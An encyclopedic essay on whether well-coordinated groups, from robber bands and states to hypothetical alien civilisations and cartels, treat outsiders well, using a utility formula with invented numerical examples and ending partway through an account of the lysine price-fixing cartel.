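# Internal coordination and the treatment of outsiders in highly organised civilisations

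## Order among members and conduct toward outsiders

Internal coordination is the ability of a group's members to agree on joint actions and carry them out, even though each might gain by leaving the work to others. Outward cooperativeness is how far a group keeps its agreements with outsiders and forgoes gains that would harm them. Both terms apply to groups of any size, from a household to a civilisation, which here means a large organised society or several that act together. Philosophers have argued since antiquity about how the two relate. A society that has stopped its members from robbing one another may have formed habits that extend to strangers, or it may only have become better at robbing them. Game theorists, biologists and students of cartels, alliances and war have since taken up the question.

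### Terms

An apartment block run by an association of flat owners can illustrate internal coordination, cohesion and outward cooperation. The owners coordinate internally when the boiler fails and they agree to replace it, each paying a share, although any one of them would get the heat even if only the others paid. Cohesion is members' willingness to stay in the group and bear costs for it, and the owners have it if they stay through a winter of building works when they could sell. The association is outwardly cooperative if it keeps to the hours for noisy work that it agreed with the house next door, and if it drops a plan for an extra storey, profitable to every owner, because the storey would block the neighbours' light.

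In an association of flat owners, the owners are members because its rules cover them and they share in its decisions. The family next door are outsiders because the association's decisions affect them, but its rules don't cover them and they have no vote. The boundary is the rule or habit that determines who counts as a member, here the clause in the deeds that ties membership to owning a flat. Some people are on the boundary, such as a lodger, who lives under the house rules but has no vote. Slaves, subject peoples and resident foreigners have held a similar position in many large societies.

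Coordination and cohesion often go together, but a group can have one without the other. Owners in a well-managed block of flats may pay every bill on time and still sell at the first good offer. A devoted family may never agree on a holiday.

### Acting together out of regard or out of fear

Joint action alone is weak evidence of why people take part. The owners may pay for the boiler because they care about one another, because each expects to come out ahead, or because the association can fine anyone who refuses. If an owner would save 300 by not paying and the fine is 500, even one who cares about nobody else will pay once the chance of a fine exceeds 60 per cent, since 0.6 × 500 = 300. If the fine is doubled, a chance of just over 30 per cent is enough. Goodwill is likewise unnecessary in an army that shoots deserters, which can hold a line even if its soldiers loathe each other.

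The treatment of outsiders depends a good deal on whether order among members rests on regard for other people or on penalties. Regard for other people might extend to outsiders, at least in principle. But a penalty applies only where someone is prepared to impose it. A law against theft among members, for example, protects a stranger only if it covers strangers too and some court will hear the stranger's complaint.

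### Regard for members and regard for outsiders

A simple formula keeps the two kinds of regard apart. Böhm, Glowacki and colleagues (2025), in *Untangling altruism and parochialism in human intergroup conflict*, describe a person's preferences as

u = x + αx_i + γx_o

Utility, u, is the score by which the person ranks possible outcomes. The person's own payoff is x, a representative fellow member's is x_i, and a representative outsider's is x_o. The weight α measures regard for members. At α = 1 a gain to a fellow member counts as much as one's own, at α = 0 it counts for nothing, and at a negative α the person would give up some of their own payoff to see a fellow member lose. The weight γ measures regard for outsiders in the same way.

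Böhm and colleagues call a person ingroup favouring when γ is smaller than α, universalist when the two are equal, and outgroup favouring when γ is larger. They also call a negative γ outgroup hate, a γ of zero outgroup neglect, and a positive γ outgroup love. Somebody with α = 0.8 and γ = 0.3 therefore favours their own group and still wishes outsiders well. Ordinary talk of "tribalism" tends to blur this difference between favouritism and hostility.

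In the algebra, the weight a raider gives to a fellow member's welfare (α) is independent of the weight given to an outsider's (γ). For example, if a raid gains the raider 2 and a fellow member 3 but leaves an outsider 6 worse off, the raider will consider it worth making whenever 2 + 3α − 6γ is above zero.

| Regard for members (α) | Regard for outsiders (γ) | Value of the raid to the raider | Raid? |
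|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 2 | Yes |
| 0 | 0.5 | −1 | No |
| 1 | 0.5 | 2 | Yes |
| 1 | 1 | −1 | No |

Solidarity can lead people to harm outsiders without any ill will toward them. The two people whose γ is 0.5 care equally about outsiders, but the selfish one stays at home, while the one who loves his comrades goes raiding because he also values their share of the booty.

When a choice does not affect outsiders, x_o is zero and γ drops out of the formula, so only α matters, as Böhm and colleagues note. Observing how people treat fellow members, for however long, therefore gives no direct measure of γ. People who are generous to fellow members may still tend to be fair to outsiders, and experiments by the same researchers found the two dispositions separable but often correlated.

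All this describes one person's preferences and applies to a civilisation only by analogy. A civilisation has no single payoff x. Its members have different values of α and γ, and its institutions determine whose values count. For example, voters who would give foreigners considerable weight may live under a ministry or trading company whose directors give foreigners none. "The γ of a civilisation" can at best be shorthand for the weight that a single decision-maker would have to put on outsiders to act as the civilisation acts. Even then, motive and conduct can differ. A state whose rulers care nothing for foreigners may keep every treaty because the other side can retaliate, so its outward cooperativeness will be high even though its γ is zero.

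### Four combinations

Since coordination and outward cooperativeness are separate properties, a group can have either, both or neither.

| | Cooperative toward outsiders | Uncooperative toward outsiders |
|---|---|---|
| Well coordinated | A fishing village that polices its own catch and also respects the limits it agreed with the next village | A pirate crew that divides its loot by strict rules and plunders every ship it meets |
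| Badly coordinated | A village of feuding families, each of which trades honestly with travellers | A mutinous army whose soldiers loot the countryside and one another |

The feuding village with honest traders is the hardest combination to sustain. Its families can each treat strangers decently, but the village as a whole can hardly promise anything. If it signs a truce but cannot control its young men, one of them can end the truce by stealing a horse. Keeping an agreement is a joint action, so a group needs some internal coordination to be a reliable partner, as it does to be a dangerous enemy.

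The right-hand column also needs careful interpretation. A group that leaves its neighbours alone because it could never organise a raid is not showing restraint, and it may stop being harmless once a competent leader takes charge.

### Robbers, kingdoms and devils

The well-organised band of criminals is the oldest example in the literature, and writers have used it in very different ways. It first appears in Book 1 of the *Republic*, which Paul Shorey translated for *Plato in Twelve Volumes* (1930). Thrasymachus, a teacher of rhetoric, praises injustice on a grand scale and holds that the best city is the one that most thoroughly enslaves other cities. Socrates asks him whether a city, an army or a gang of thieves could achieve anything together if its members wronged one another. Thrasymachus admits that it could not. Socrates concludes that men who succeed in a joint crime must have had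 enough justice among them not to wrong each other while they attacked their victims, and that complete scoundrels could not act together at all.

Plato meant this argument as a defence of justice. On this account, the unjust city is strong because of whatever justice it has left, and Socrates goes on to argue that injustice inside a single person is just as crippling. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Callicles and Thrasymachus* counts the argument as the fourth of five against Thrasymachus and remarks that nobody ever finds the set very convincing, partly because Socrates has not yet established what justice is, as he himself complains.

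Roslyn Weiss argues in *Socrates and Thrasymachus on Perfect and Imperfect Injustice* that a city that enslaves other cities is unjust because of what it does to them. Fair dealing among its own citizens does not change that; it only helps the city enslave them more effectively. To infer that a whole is just because its parts deal justly is the fallacy of composition, which Weiss finds Socrates committing later, in the fourth book of the *Republic*. Weiss also observes that Thrasymachus never had any reason to deny that cooperation helps in a joint venture. Weiss does concede that the best inner order in a city or a soul makes wrongdoing less likely, even though justice does not consist in that order.

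Later philosophers mostly tried to play down the robbers' virtue, and Shorey's notes to Plato collect several examples. John Locke denied that honour among thieves proves justice innate, since thieves keep its rules as a convenience within their own communities. Leslie Stephen called a thief's loyalty to the gang a spurious or class morality. Herbert Spencer held that a society cannot succeed in joint aggression against outsiders if there is much aggression among its members. On Locke's account, the robbers need the least virtue, since they can keep their bargains with α at zero. Spencer's account is the most worrying for the neighbours, because it makes peace at home a condition of successful attack.

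Augustine, writing in the early fifth century, argued that size and order do not make a power respectable. In *How Like Kingdoms Without Justice are to Robberies*, a chapter of *The City of God*, he asks what kingdoms without justice are except large robberies. Like a state, he writes, a robber band has a chief whose authority the men accept, a pact that binds them, and an agreed rule for dividing the booty. If the band grows until it holds cities and subdues peoples, it gains the name of kingdom "not by the removal of covetousness, but by the addition of impunity". He also recounts a captured pirate's reply to Alexander the Great, that he is called a robber because he has one small ship, while Alexander is called an emperor because he has a fleet.

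Augustine returns to robbers in the nineteenth book of *The City of God*, this time to show that every creature wants peace of some kind. Robbers keep peace with their comrades so that they can attack other people more effectively and more safely. At home, a robber scolds and punishes his household until it is quiet, and if a whole city offered to obey him like this, he would come out of hiding and reign as a king, as greedy as before. Augustine writes that wicked men would like everyone to submit to their peace, whether through love or fear. He ranks such a peace far below a just one but does not deny that it is a form of order. He valued even imperfect order. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Augustine* describes the state in his thought as both a punishment for fallen humanity and a partial remedy, which maintains what little peace is possible.

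The conqueror in that passage makes outsiders into members by placing them under his own laws, a possibility that neither side of the argument about Plato considers. This reduces the number of outsiders but may leave the conquered no better off.

Immanuel Kant argued in *Toward Perpetual Peace* (1795) that a lawful state does not require good citizens. He wrote that even a nation of devils could solve the problem of forming a state, provided they were intelligent. The devils need general laws for their own preservation, but each is secretly inclined to exempt himself. They therefore need a constitution under which their private intentions check one another, so that in public they behave as if they had no evil intentions.

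Readers disagree about how well Kant's devils could cooperate on their own. Otfried Höffe takes them to be purely prudent beings who cooperate when it is to their mutual advantage. Bark (2025), in *Evil, yet righteous*, thinks they are worse than that, ready to enslave and kill for a larger share, and argues that self-interest left alone would more probably end in barbarism. On this reading, coercive law keeps the devils in order, and one who obeys it only out of self-interest still counts as righteous in the legal sense, the only sense that concerns a state. But if the judges and constables are devils too, it is unclear who would enforce the law. *Kants Volk von Teufeln und sein Staat*, a German essay on the passage, examines whether Kant's idea is consistent and argues that his accounts of deterrence and punishment rest on a presupposition about most members of the community. Every state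 has a fair number of devils, but a population made up entirely of them may therefore be harder to govern than Kant supposed.

Kant's constitution for a nation of devils governs only how the devils treat one another, and he knew that this leaves foreigners unprotected. He writes that a people can resolve to have no war among themselves by setting up a supreme power to settle their disputes, but separate states have no such power above them and can rely only on a free federation. He thought republics were by nature inclined toward peace. He was also scathing about the civilised trading nations of Europe. They had courts, contracts and parliaments or councils at home, but in America, Africa and the Spice Islands they "counted the inhabitants as nothing", and in India they brought in soldiers under the pretext of trade.

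### Coordination at its limit

The philosopher Nick Bostrom called the extreme case a singleton. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom 2005) defines it as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, able to prevent any threat to its own supremacy and to control the main features of its domain, such as taxation and the allocation of territory. A democratic world republic, a world dictatorship or a sufficiently powerful superintelligent machine could be a singleton. All of them would be able to solve global coordination problems, such as preventing an arms race or a wasteful scramble to colonise space.

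In a 1998 mailing-list message, *Re: SI: Singleton and programming*, Bostrom tied the idea of a singleton to global efficiency. He anticipated the question "efficient for what?" and answered that the singleton hypothesis, which holds that intelligent life from Earth will eventually form a singleton, does not specify this. The later paper accordingly allows for good, bad and neutral singletons. A bad singleton would be worse than a bad state, because rivals can overtake or invade a bad state and its people can emigrate, while a singleton has no such neighbours.

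A singleton can still have outsiders. The definition excludes independent powers within reach, but it allows for powerless beings whom the order affects and whose interests it ignores. One of Bostrom's routes to a singleton is the spread of a moral code whose followers favour one another, until joining is in everyone's interest. Anyone who cannot join, or whom the followers do not recognise as having joined, remains an outsider even in a perfectly coordinated world.

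### Compatibility, correlation and cause

Arguments about order and outsiders often shift between three claims that need different evidence. The first is that a group can be orderly within and still harm outsiders. A single clear case is enough to show this, and Kant's trading nations provide a real one for readers who distrust the hypothetical example of robbers. Anyone who says that a well-coordinated society *must* treat outsiders well has to explain such cases away.

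A correlation describes what usually happens across many groups, so anecdotes about pirates cannot settle whether well-coordinated groups tend to treat outsiders better or worse than badly coordinated ones do. The answer also depends on how one measures harm. Coordination lets a group do more, so a well-organised people with ships may do far more total harm than a disorganised people without them, yet pass up a larger share of its chances to do harm. Weiss's concession about inner order is a claim about likelihood, and it is consistent with all of Weiss's case against Socrates.

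Even a firm correlation would not establish the cause. Wealth might give a society both good courts at home and less reason to plunder abroad. The influence could also run the other way, with conflict abroad uniting a society's members. Or internal order might have two opposite effects, since it helps a society both to attack and to keep its promises, and the balance between them could differ from one society to the next. A causal claim is about what would happen to outsiders if the same society became better coordinated and nothing else changed. If a robber band adopts a fairer division of the booty, it will probably rob more successfully. Plato's argument does not cover whether its members would also come to think differently about the people they rob.

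## The argument that an advanced civilisation must be peaceful toward others

The boldest claim that order among members benefits outsiders comes from writers on extraterrestrial life. Many of them expect any civilisation that has had powerful technology for a long time to treat strangers well, because a violent one would already have destroyed itself. Nobody has detected such a civilisation, so the claim rests on reasoning and on human history. The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

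1. Survival: great technical power destroys any society that does not control violence among its own members.
2. Cooperation: a society can control that violence only if its members cooperate on a large scale.
3. Extension: the traits that make members cooperate on a large scale also make them treat outsiders well.
4. Conclusion: a civilisation that has long had great technical power treats outsiders well.

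### Who has held it

The astronomer Carl Sagan thought it pointless to worry about the intentions of an advanced civilisation. If its members had survived so long, he wrote, they had probably "learned to live with themselves and others". He suspected that people who feared aliens were projecting their guilt about humanity's own conquests. In organism.earth's *Who Speaks for Earth?*, a transcript from his television series *Cosmos*, Sagan says that some civilisations promptly use their technology to destroy themselves, while others perhaps learn to live with "their technology and themselves". This version omits "and others", the words that apply the claim to outsiders and so introduce the extension premise.

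In Cato Unbound's *SETI, METI and the paradox of extraterrestrial life* (2014), the science-fiction writer David Brin traces Sagan's reasoning to the fear of nuclear war. Sagan believed that humanity had to grow up or annihilate itself, and that the same was true of every species that reached this stage. Brin points out that the idea also helped Sagan explain why nobody has heard from the civilisations he expected to exist, since the aggressive ones would have destroyed themselves.

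Sagan made weaker claims elsewhere. In *The Quest for Extraterrestrial Intelligence*, he wrote that a single message from space would prove that a species can live through its "technological adolescence". That would show that the senders had survived, but not how they treat other civilisations. In *The Search for Signals from Space* (1993), he took up the objection that advanced civilisations have always ruined slightly more backward ones. He answered "Certainly", then reassured readers that a search programme only listens and so does not reveal anyone's position.

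In *Networking with Our Galactic Neighbors*, Albert Harrison guessed that most advanced civilisations are peaceful. He reasoned that high technology and almost limitless resources would remove some of the traditional causes of war. He cited John Mueller and the military historian John Keegan, who both thought that war among humans was disappearing, and computer simulations in which states that never started wars but joined defensive alliances outlasted belligerent ones. He concluded that selfish societies probably don't last long enough to make contact with anyone, though he allowed that a dangerous one might exist. In *What Role Will Extraterrestrials Play In Humanity's Future?*, Allen Tough expected advanced species to want to give younger civilisations a good deal of help.

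In *Aliens*, Peter Turchin recalls a similar assumption in the science fiction he read while growing up in the Soviet Union. In those novels, a society able to travel between the stars had usually also reached communism, with no classes, no state and plenty for everyone. The visitors meant no harm, and the suspense lay in how the two species would come to understand each other. Turchin, who studies history as cultural evolution, considers the Marxist theory behind these stories thoroughly discredited. He also mentions an equally hopeful Western version, in which every advanced society is democratic, free-market and benign. Both versions rely on a law of history under which technical and moral progress occur together, rather than on the premises about survival and cooperation.

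### Surviving one's own weapons

A good argument supports the survival premise. Wright (2010), in *Ethics for Extraterrestrials*, observes that humans acquired the means to wreck their planet well before the means to leave their solar system. He suggests that this order may result from how any inquisitive species discovers the laws of physics. If so, every species that reaches the stars must first have lived for some time with weapons that could have destroyed it.

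But a species can survive such a period in more than one way. It may be lucky. One government might seize all the dangerous weapons, as in the bad kind of singleton that Bostrom allowed for, or one nation might end its planet's wars by exterminating the others. A species with colonies on several worlds could survive a war that ruined one of them. In *Would Contact with Extraterrestrials Benefit or Harm Humanity?*, a survey of possible encounters, Baum, Haqq-Misra and Domagal-Goldman (2011) add the case of a civilisation that expands exponentially, collapses, recovers and starts expanding again.

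The survival premise is plausible as a tendency, but it applies only to conduct that endangers the civilisation itself. Baum and colleagues write that noncooperation is a risky strategy and that noncooperative civilisations may tend to die sooner. That is likely when the other side can retaliate. Destroying a much weaker neighbour carries no such risk, unless a stronger third party might intervene.

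### What large-scale cooperation requires

Air & Space Magazine's *The Science of Aliens, Part I* gives an astrobiologist's reasoning for the cooperation premise. Each generation of an intelligent species has to pass on what it has learned, which requires a social structure that too much aggression would damage. Humans have a savage history, yet for long periods they mostly get along, and complex societies would be impossible if they didn't. The same would probably be true of technically advanced aliens.

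The article also describes bees, ants and termites, which cooperate in huge colonies, build elaborate nests and in some cases farm. Genes determine much of their behaviour, and the astrobiologist doubts that such a species could adapt well enough to new conditions. Still, their colonies show that large-scale cooperation does not require sympathy or moral thought.

Human cooperation often began with force. Morris (2012), in *The Evolution of War*, argues that the spread of farming made it harder for groups that lost wars to move away. Over the long run, larger societies absorbed them. Governments then pacified the enlarged group, which made the descendants of the defeated safer than their ancestors and, as a side effect, made the group richer.

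If Morris is right, the traits behind large-scale cooperation may include obedience and fear of punishment as well as kindness. The cooperation premise is true either way, but the extension premise is believable only if the cooperation came mostly from kindness or something like it.

### The step from members to outsiders

If the survival and cooperation premises are both true without exception, we know only that an advanced civilisation's members rarely kill one another and can work together in enormous numbers. In Böhm and colleagues' formula, this means that they have high regard for one another (α), effective penalties, or both, but their regard for outsiders (γ) could have any value. The science writers Gilster and Cooper call it simplistic to assume that aliens who have survived so long must be peaceful, and they raise the possibility of a xenophobic civilisation. A civilisation whose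 members loved one another but hated all outsiders could satisfy both premises, so the conclusion about outsiders depends entirely on the extension premise.

Wright argues that the extension might fail because natural selection produces creatures prone to belligerent self-interest. When individuals submerge their own interests in those of a clan, tribe or nation, the belligerence tends to move up to the level of the group. His example is the European explorers, who were very polite to one another while they slaughtered natives. He quotes the biologist Richard Alexander, who called this pattern "within-group amity" and "between-group enmity". On this view, a society may be orderly because its members are united against outsiders.

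Some optimistic accounts contain the gap, apparently without their writers noticing. A Big Think article describes aliens who have lasted for millions of years because they shared their resources fairly and stopped plundering the creatures around them. They came to see themselves as fundamentally united because they belonged to the same species, lived on the same planet and drew on the same resources. None of those reasons would apply to a visitor from Earth. The aliens also changed how they treated other species on their planet, but the article says they did so because their own survival depended on it.

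Harrison's evidence has a different weakness. His simulations and the historians he cites deal directly with conduct toward other states, so he does not need the extension premise. But he concludes from the historical record that large and powerful societies are ceasing to fight *one another*. That conclusion is compatible with any treatment of the small and weak, and humans would be small and weak in nearly every scenario these writers discuss.

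### Fewer deaths per head and bigger wars

The decline of violence among humans seems to offer better support. Steven Pinker argued in *The Better Angels of Our Nature* that people have become less violent and more moral, empathic and reasonable. If that has happened to one species as it advanced, it may have happened to others, and gone much further. Gilster and Cooper note that many academics have questioned Pinker's analysis. Turchin, however, accepts that violence has declined. He writes that the trend had more ups and downs than Pinker suggests, but that a person's chance of being killed by another human fell at least tenfold over a few thousand years.

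Turchin argues in reply that violence fell mainly because people became able to cooperate in larger and larger groups, which suppressed fighting among their own members. Wars between the groups grew larger, but populations grew even faster, so each person's chance of dying in a war still fell. Turchin credits the anthropologist Lawrence Keeley with stating earlier that total violence can rise while the rate per person falls.

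In an invented example, a region has 100,000 people living in small bands and, much later, 10 million living in a few large states.

| Invented figures for one year | Small bands | Large states |
|---|---|---|
| Population | 100,000 | 10,000,000 |
| Killings inside groups | 300 | 2,000 |
| Killings between groups | 200 | 8,000 |
| All killings | 500 | 10,000 |
| Killings as a share of the population | 0.5% | 0.1% |

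The average inhabitant's risk of being killed has fallen to a fifth of what it was, even though the number of killings has risen twentyfold and the number between groups fortyfold. The risk of being killed by another group has also fallen, from 0.2 per cent to 0.08 per cent. Better policing at home and a larger population are enough to produce these figures, even if people in the large states care no more about foreigners than their ancestors did.

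The large states have made life safer for their inhabitants. A hundred regions of small bands would hold the same 10 million people and suffer 50,000 killings a year, so it would be unfair to conclude that people in the large states are more violent. The rate of killings per head is the right measure of the inhabitants' safety, but it is a poor guide for a newcomer, who was never part of the population over which the killings are averaged and who now faces armies instead of bands.

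Turchin writes that wars between culturally dissimilar peoples have been much more likely to end in atrocity and genocide than wars between similar ones. Most people are reluctant to kill other humans, but they can overcome this by persuading themselves that a very different people is not really human, after which war becomes something like pest control. Extraterrestrials would not have to persuade themselves, since we would not be members of their species. Turchin calls the historical pattern strong but gives no figures for it in the essay, and he acknowledges that the extrapolation to aliens holds only if they evolved under pressures similar to ours.

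Sagan had drawn nearly the opposite lesson from the same dissimilarity. He hoped that contact with beings profoundly unlike us would make the differences between human races, nations and religions look insignificant, so that old animosities might fade. The two predictions are compatible, because Sagan's is about how humans would treat one another after contact and Turchin's is about how humans and aliens would treat each other.

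Turchin uses the arrival of Europeans in the Americas as a historical model. The Europeans conquered and enslaved some peoples and committed genocide against others. They converted most of the survivors to Christianity, and most came to speak European languages. But Eurasian germs caused much of the initial devastation. Baum and colleagues treat disease as a danger whatever the visitors' ethics, so the devastation it caused in the Americas shows little about how far the Europeans' regard for one another extended to outsiders.

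Turchin's explanation removes the fall in violence as evidence for the extension premise, but it does not prove the premise false. Sympathy for strangers may have grown over the same centuries, but deaths per head would look much the same whether or not it had.

### The case for extension

The best defence of the extension premise appeals to moral reflection. Wright takes it from the philosopher Peter Singer's *The Expanding Circle* (1981). Citizens of one Greek city-state once regarded citizens of another as subhuman, but many people now believe that people of every race and creed deserve decent treatment. Singer argues that natural selection supplies the first moral intuitions, and that reflection, reason and discussion then develop them until they gain a momentum of their own. He thinks moral concern could eventually reach every being capable of feeling.

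A man who objects to being robbed has to give his neighbours a reason they can accept, and the fact that he is the victim is not enough. He may say that robbery causes suffering, but that reason applies to anyone who can suffer, including people across the border, and someone will eventually point this out. Members of a large society that settles its disputes by argument constantly practise this kind of reasoning.

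But the robbed man could instead say that his neighbours should leave him alone because he pays taxes and serves in the militia as they do. That reason is also general, since it covers every member equally, but it does not cover outsiders. Reflection leads people to care about outsiders only if they come to see membership as an arbitrary ground for concern, and a society could cooperate very well for a very long time without taking that step.

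Wright's second defence avoids part of this difficulty. He argues that humanity may not survive its weapons unless people get much better at seeing things from the perspective of those very different from themselves, including their enemies. Police and treaties may not be enough when small non-state groups can threaten general chaos. Survival would then depend directly on some understanding of outsiders, and any species that survived might have acquired a real respect for sentient life in the process.

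A general can understand an enemy well without caring about them. The enemies in Wright's example can also strike back, which gives people a selfish reason to consider them, as Wright acknowledges. In his book *Nonzero* he had argued that moral progress owed more to interdependence than to pure reason, and he attributes the decline of American prejudice against the Japanese after 1945 mainly to trade and the Cold War alliance. A species that grants moral standing only when it benefits from doing so might well strip a defenceless planet of its resources. Wright also finds his more hopeful argument "less than wholly reassuring", because most species would fail such a demanding test.

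Richards (2019), in *HPS Colloquium Robert Richards*, defends a stronger thesis, that moral judgments are objective and binding on everyone even though our capacity to make them evolved. He argues that we cannot coherently conceive of an alien race with a radically different moral system, which the philosopher Michael Ruse and the biologist E. O. Wilson had supposed possible. This offers little reassurance, because sharing a moral system has not protected people in the past. The explorers in Wright's example had the same moral capacity as the people they killed.

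Another argument relies on temperament rather than reflection. *The Science of Aliens* describes *Ardipithecus ramidus*, a human ancestor of more than four million years ago, as less aggressive than chimpanzees and gorillas because females chose their own partners. Its groups were supposedly both more stable internally and more tolerant of outsiders. If so, one trait produced both effects, as the extension premise requires. But this account is a reconstruction of an extinct species' social life, and it concerns small groups of apes.

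Evidence from human societies suggests that habits meant for dealing with outsiders can also affect how people treat each other at home. According to *Toward the Evolution of a More Civil World*, parents in warlike societies train their sons to be aggressive so that they become brave and successful warriors. The training carries over into the rest of life, and those societies have higher rates of homicide and assault. It does not follow that gentleness within a society extends to outsiders, as the extension premise requires, but the finding does make it harder to believe that people can keep entirely separate characters for home and abroad.

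A direct test would have to look at outsiders whom a society could harm without any loss to itself, because they are weak, have nothing it wants to trade for and have no powerful allies. Researchers would need to find that better-ordered societies treat such outsiders better, and that treatment improves when internal order improves while trade and threats stay the same. To attribute the improvement to reflection, they would also have to find members giving up a profitable abuse because they could no longer justify it.

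Other animals come close to meeting the description, and humans have treated them badly. The geographer Jared Diamond, whom Baum and colleagues quote, observes that humans have killed, dissected and displaced chimpanzees and gorillas, much as they have unfamiliar peoples. Singer's campaign for animals shows that some people reach a concern for other species through reasoning, but so far they have not determined how humans as a whole behave.

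### Harm from a civilisation that cares about everyone

Even if reflection did lead a civilisation to extend its values fully to outsiders, they might not be safe. Baum and colleagues distinguish a selfish civilisation, which intrinsically values only its own lives or welfare, from a universalist one, which values the same things equally wherever they occur. Universalism among humans is commonly associated with peace. Baum and colleagues think this is because humans are so alike that conflict makes nearly everyone worse off. A universalist civilisation very different from ours might conclude that there would be more of whatever it values if humanity were gone.

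In another invented example, a planet supports 10 billion outsiders, and a universalist civilisation could use the same resources to support 15 billion of its own people. If the civilisation values the number of lives and counts each one equally, so that α and γ are both 1, replacing the outsiders is a gain of 5 billion lives, even though the civilisation does not favour its own members. Replacing them would be a loss only if γ were above 1.5, meaning that the civilisation valued an outsider's life more than one and a half times as highly as a member's.

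A civilisation that valued other civilisations might still destroy us. Baum and colleagues imagine observers who want as many civilisations as possible to flourish and who notice humanity's rapid growth, perhaps from the greenhouse gases that are changing the spectrum of Earth's atmosphere. These observers would prefer us to change our ways, but if they doubted that we could, they might destroy us before we became harder to stop and a danger to others. Baum and colleagues put no probability on this, but they find a human precedent in the few people who argue, for the sake of ecosystems, that humanity should not exist or should be far smaller. *Universalist ethics in extraterrestrial encounter* (Baum, 2010) had already found that encounters involving universalists could end with one civilisation destroying the other, or with both racing to commit suicide first. Such a race would make sense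 if each were convinced that the other would make better use of what it left behind.

Turchin reaches a similar conclusion by considering culture. Even aliens who held all life sacred, and so would not exterminate us, might commit what he calls ethnocide, the more or less complete replacement of one culture by another. They might be appalled that almost half of humanity lived on less than $2.50 a day, and impose a worldwide redistribution of income. At worst, he writes, they might judge us such bad stewards of the planet that they cut our numbers to 500 million, which would hardly be consistent with holding life sacred but could be consistent with other high ideals.

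Missionaries are hard to classify as either selfish or universalist. Baum and colleagues list the urge to spread one's beliefs among the selfish motives for harming us. Yet someone who converts strangers by force may sincerely believe he is saving them and give their welfare as much weight as his own. A high γ does not determine who decides what the outsiders' welfare consists of.

Caring about everyone does not guarantee that a civilisation will keep its treaties, and fear can make a state keep them even if it cares nothing for foreigners. Suppose the universalists in the invented example had signed a treaty leaving the 10 billion outsiders their planet. They would still count breaking it as a gain of 5 billion lives, unless they also valued keeping promises or feared the consequences.

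## Cartels and the people they leave out

We have no record of advanced aliens' behaviour to test theories against, but courts and economists have described many cartels in detail. A cartel is a group of firms that agree to stop competing with one another, usually by fixing prices or limiting how much each will sell. Simple arithmetic shows who gains from a cartel and who loses.

People choose an agreement for its effect on themselves. Outsiders have no say in the terms, so nothing in the bargaining keeps their losses below the members' gains. An agreement can therefore be the best one available for every member and still cause a net loss once outsiders are counted.

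### Three firms and their buyers

Suppose three firms make the same product at a cost of 10 per unit. The price is P = 100 − Q, where Q is the total quantity they sell.

If the firms compete, each chooses its output while taking the output of the other two as given. A firm whose rivals make 45 units between them earns most by making 22.5. Because the firms are identical, all three settle on that figure. Together they sell 67.5 units at a price of 32.5, and each earns 22.5 × 22.5 = 506.25.

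If the three firms form a cartel, they choose the total output, Q, that maximises their joint profit, Q × (90 − Q). That total is 45 units, 15 from each firm. The price rises to 55, and each firm earns 675.

Economists measure how much buyers benefit from a market by their surplus, which is what they would have been willing to pay minus what they do pay. Here it equals Q²/2.

| | Competition | Cartel | Change |
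|---|---|---|---|
| Quantity sold | 67.5 | 45 | −22.5 |
| Price | 32.5 | 55 | +22.5 |
| Profit of the three firms | 1,518.75 | 2,025.00 | +506.25 |
| Buyers' surplus | 2,278.13 | 1,012.50 | −1,265.63 |
| Firms and buyers together | 3,796.88 | 3,037.50 | −759.38 |

Buyers lose 2.5 for every 1 that the firms gain. Most of the buyers' loss, 1,012.50, is the extra they pay for the 45 units they still buy, which goes to the firms. The other 253.13 is the benefit buyers would have had from the 22.5 units they no longer buy. The firms also give up the 506.25 they used to earn on those units. Nobody receives these last two amounts, which add up to the net loss of 759.38.

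With the total payoffs of the other firms and of the buyers put in, the formula from Böhm and colleagues gives the level of regard for buyers (γ) above which a firm would refuse to join. A firm that cares nothing for its partners gains 168.75 by joining, and its threshold is 0.13. A firm that values its partners' profits as highly as its own counts a gain of 506.25, which raises the threshold to 0.4. As with the raiders, loyalty to fellow members makes it easier to accept harm to outsiders.

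### Why discipline among the firms hurts buyers

Each member is tempted to cheat. If two firms keep to 15 units, the third earns most by making 30. The price falls to 40, and the cheat earns 900 instead of 675, while each partner's profit falls to 450. Buyers gain 787.50, so firms and buyers together are 562.50 better off.

Whether the cartel holds depends on how much the firms care about the future. Suppose they meet in round after round, and any cheating ends the cartel for good. Let δ be the weight a firm gives to a payoff in the next round compared with the same payoff now. Keeping the agreement is worth 675 / (1 − δ). Cheating is worth 900 once and 506.25 in every later round, or 900 + 506.25δ / (1 − δ). Keeping the agreement is at least as good when

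δ ≥ (900 − 675) / (900 − 506.25) ≈ 0.57

Less patient firms can still collude by agreeing on a milder restriction, which leaves less to gain by cheating. The table gives the highest price that three equal firms can sustain at different values of δ.

| Weight on the next round (δ) | Price | Profit of each firm | Buyers' loss compared with competition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 32.50 | 506.25 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 39.61 | 596.00 | 454.36 |
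| 0.4 | 47.50 | 656.25 | 900.00 |
| 0.57 or more | 55.00 | 675.00 | 1,265.63 |

Faster monitoring has a similar effect to patience. If the other firms need two rounds to notice cheating, the full cartel price holds only when δ is at least 0.76, and if they need twelve, δ must be at least 0.95. A cartel that speeds up its sales reports can therefore charge more, even if its members are no more patient. Buyers are protected mainly because the firms cannot trust one another. Mutual loyalty would also sustain the cartel price, since firms that valued one another's profits as highly as their own would never take 225 at a cost of 450 to their partners.

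### The lysine cartel

Lysine is an amino acid that farmers add to animal feed to make chickens and pigs grow. *United States of America v. Michael D. Andreas and Terrance S. Wilson* (Kanne, 2000) describes how lysine producers fixed its price. Until 1991, three Japanese and South Korean companies dominated the market and sometimes agreed on prices, which went as high as $3.00 a pound. Then the American company Archer Daniels Midland (ADM) opened what was meant to be the world's largest lysine plant, and a second Korean firm, Cheil, also started production. The price war that followed cut the price to about 70 cents a pound.

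In June 1992 ADM met the two Japanese producers in Mexico City, partly to stay out of reach of American antitrust law. They agreed on prices easily but quarrelled over quantities. ADM wanted a third of the market, which Ajinomoto, the Japanese industry leader, thought far too much. They raised prices anyway, to $1.05. In the spring of 1993 the price fell again because, without quotas, each firm had a reason to undercut the agreed price, and the others had to match the cut or lose sales.

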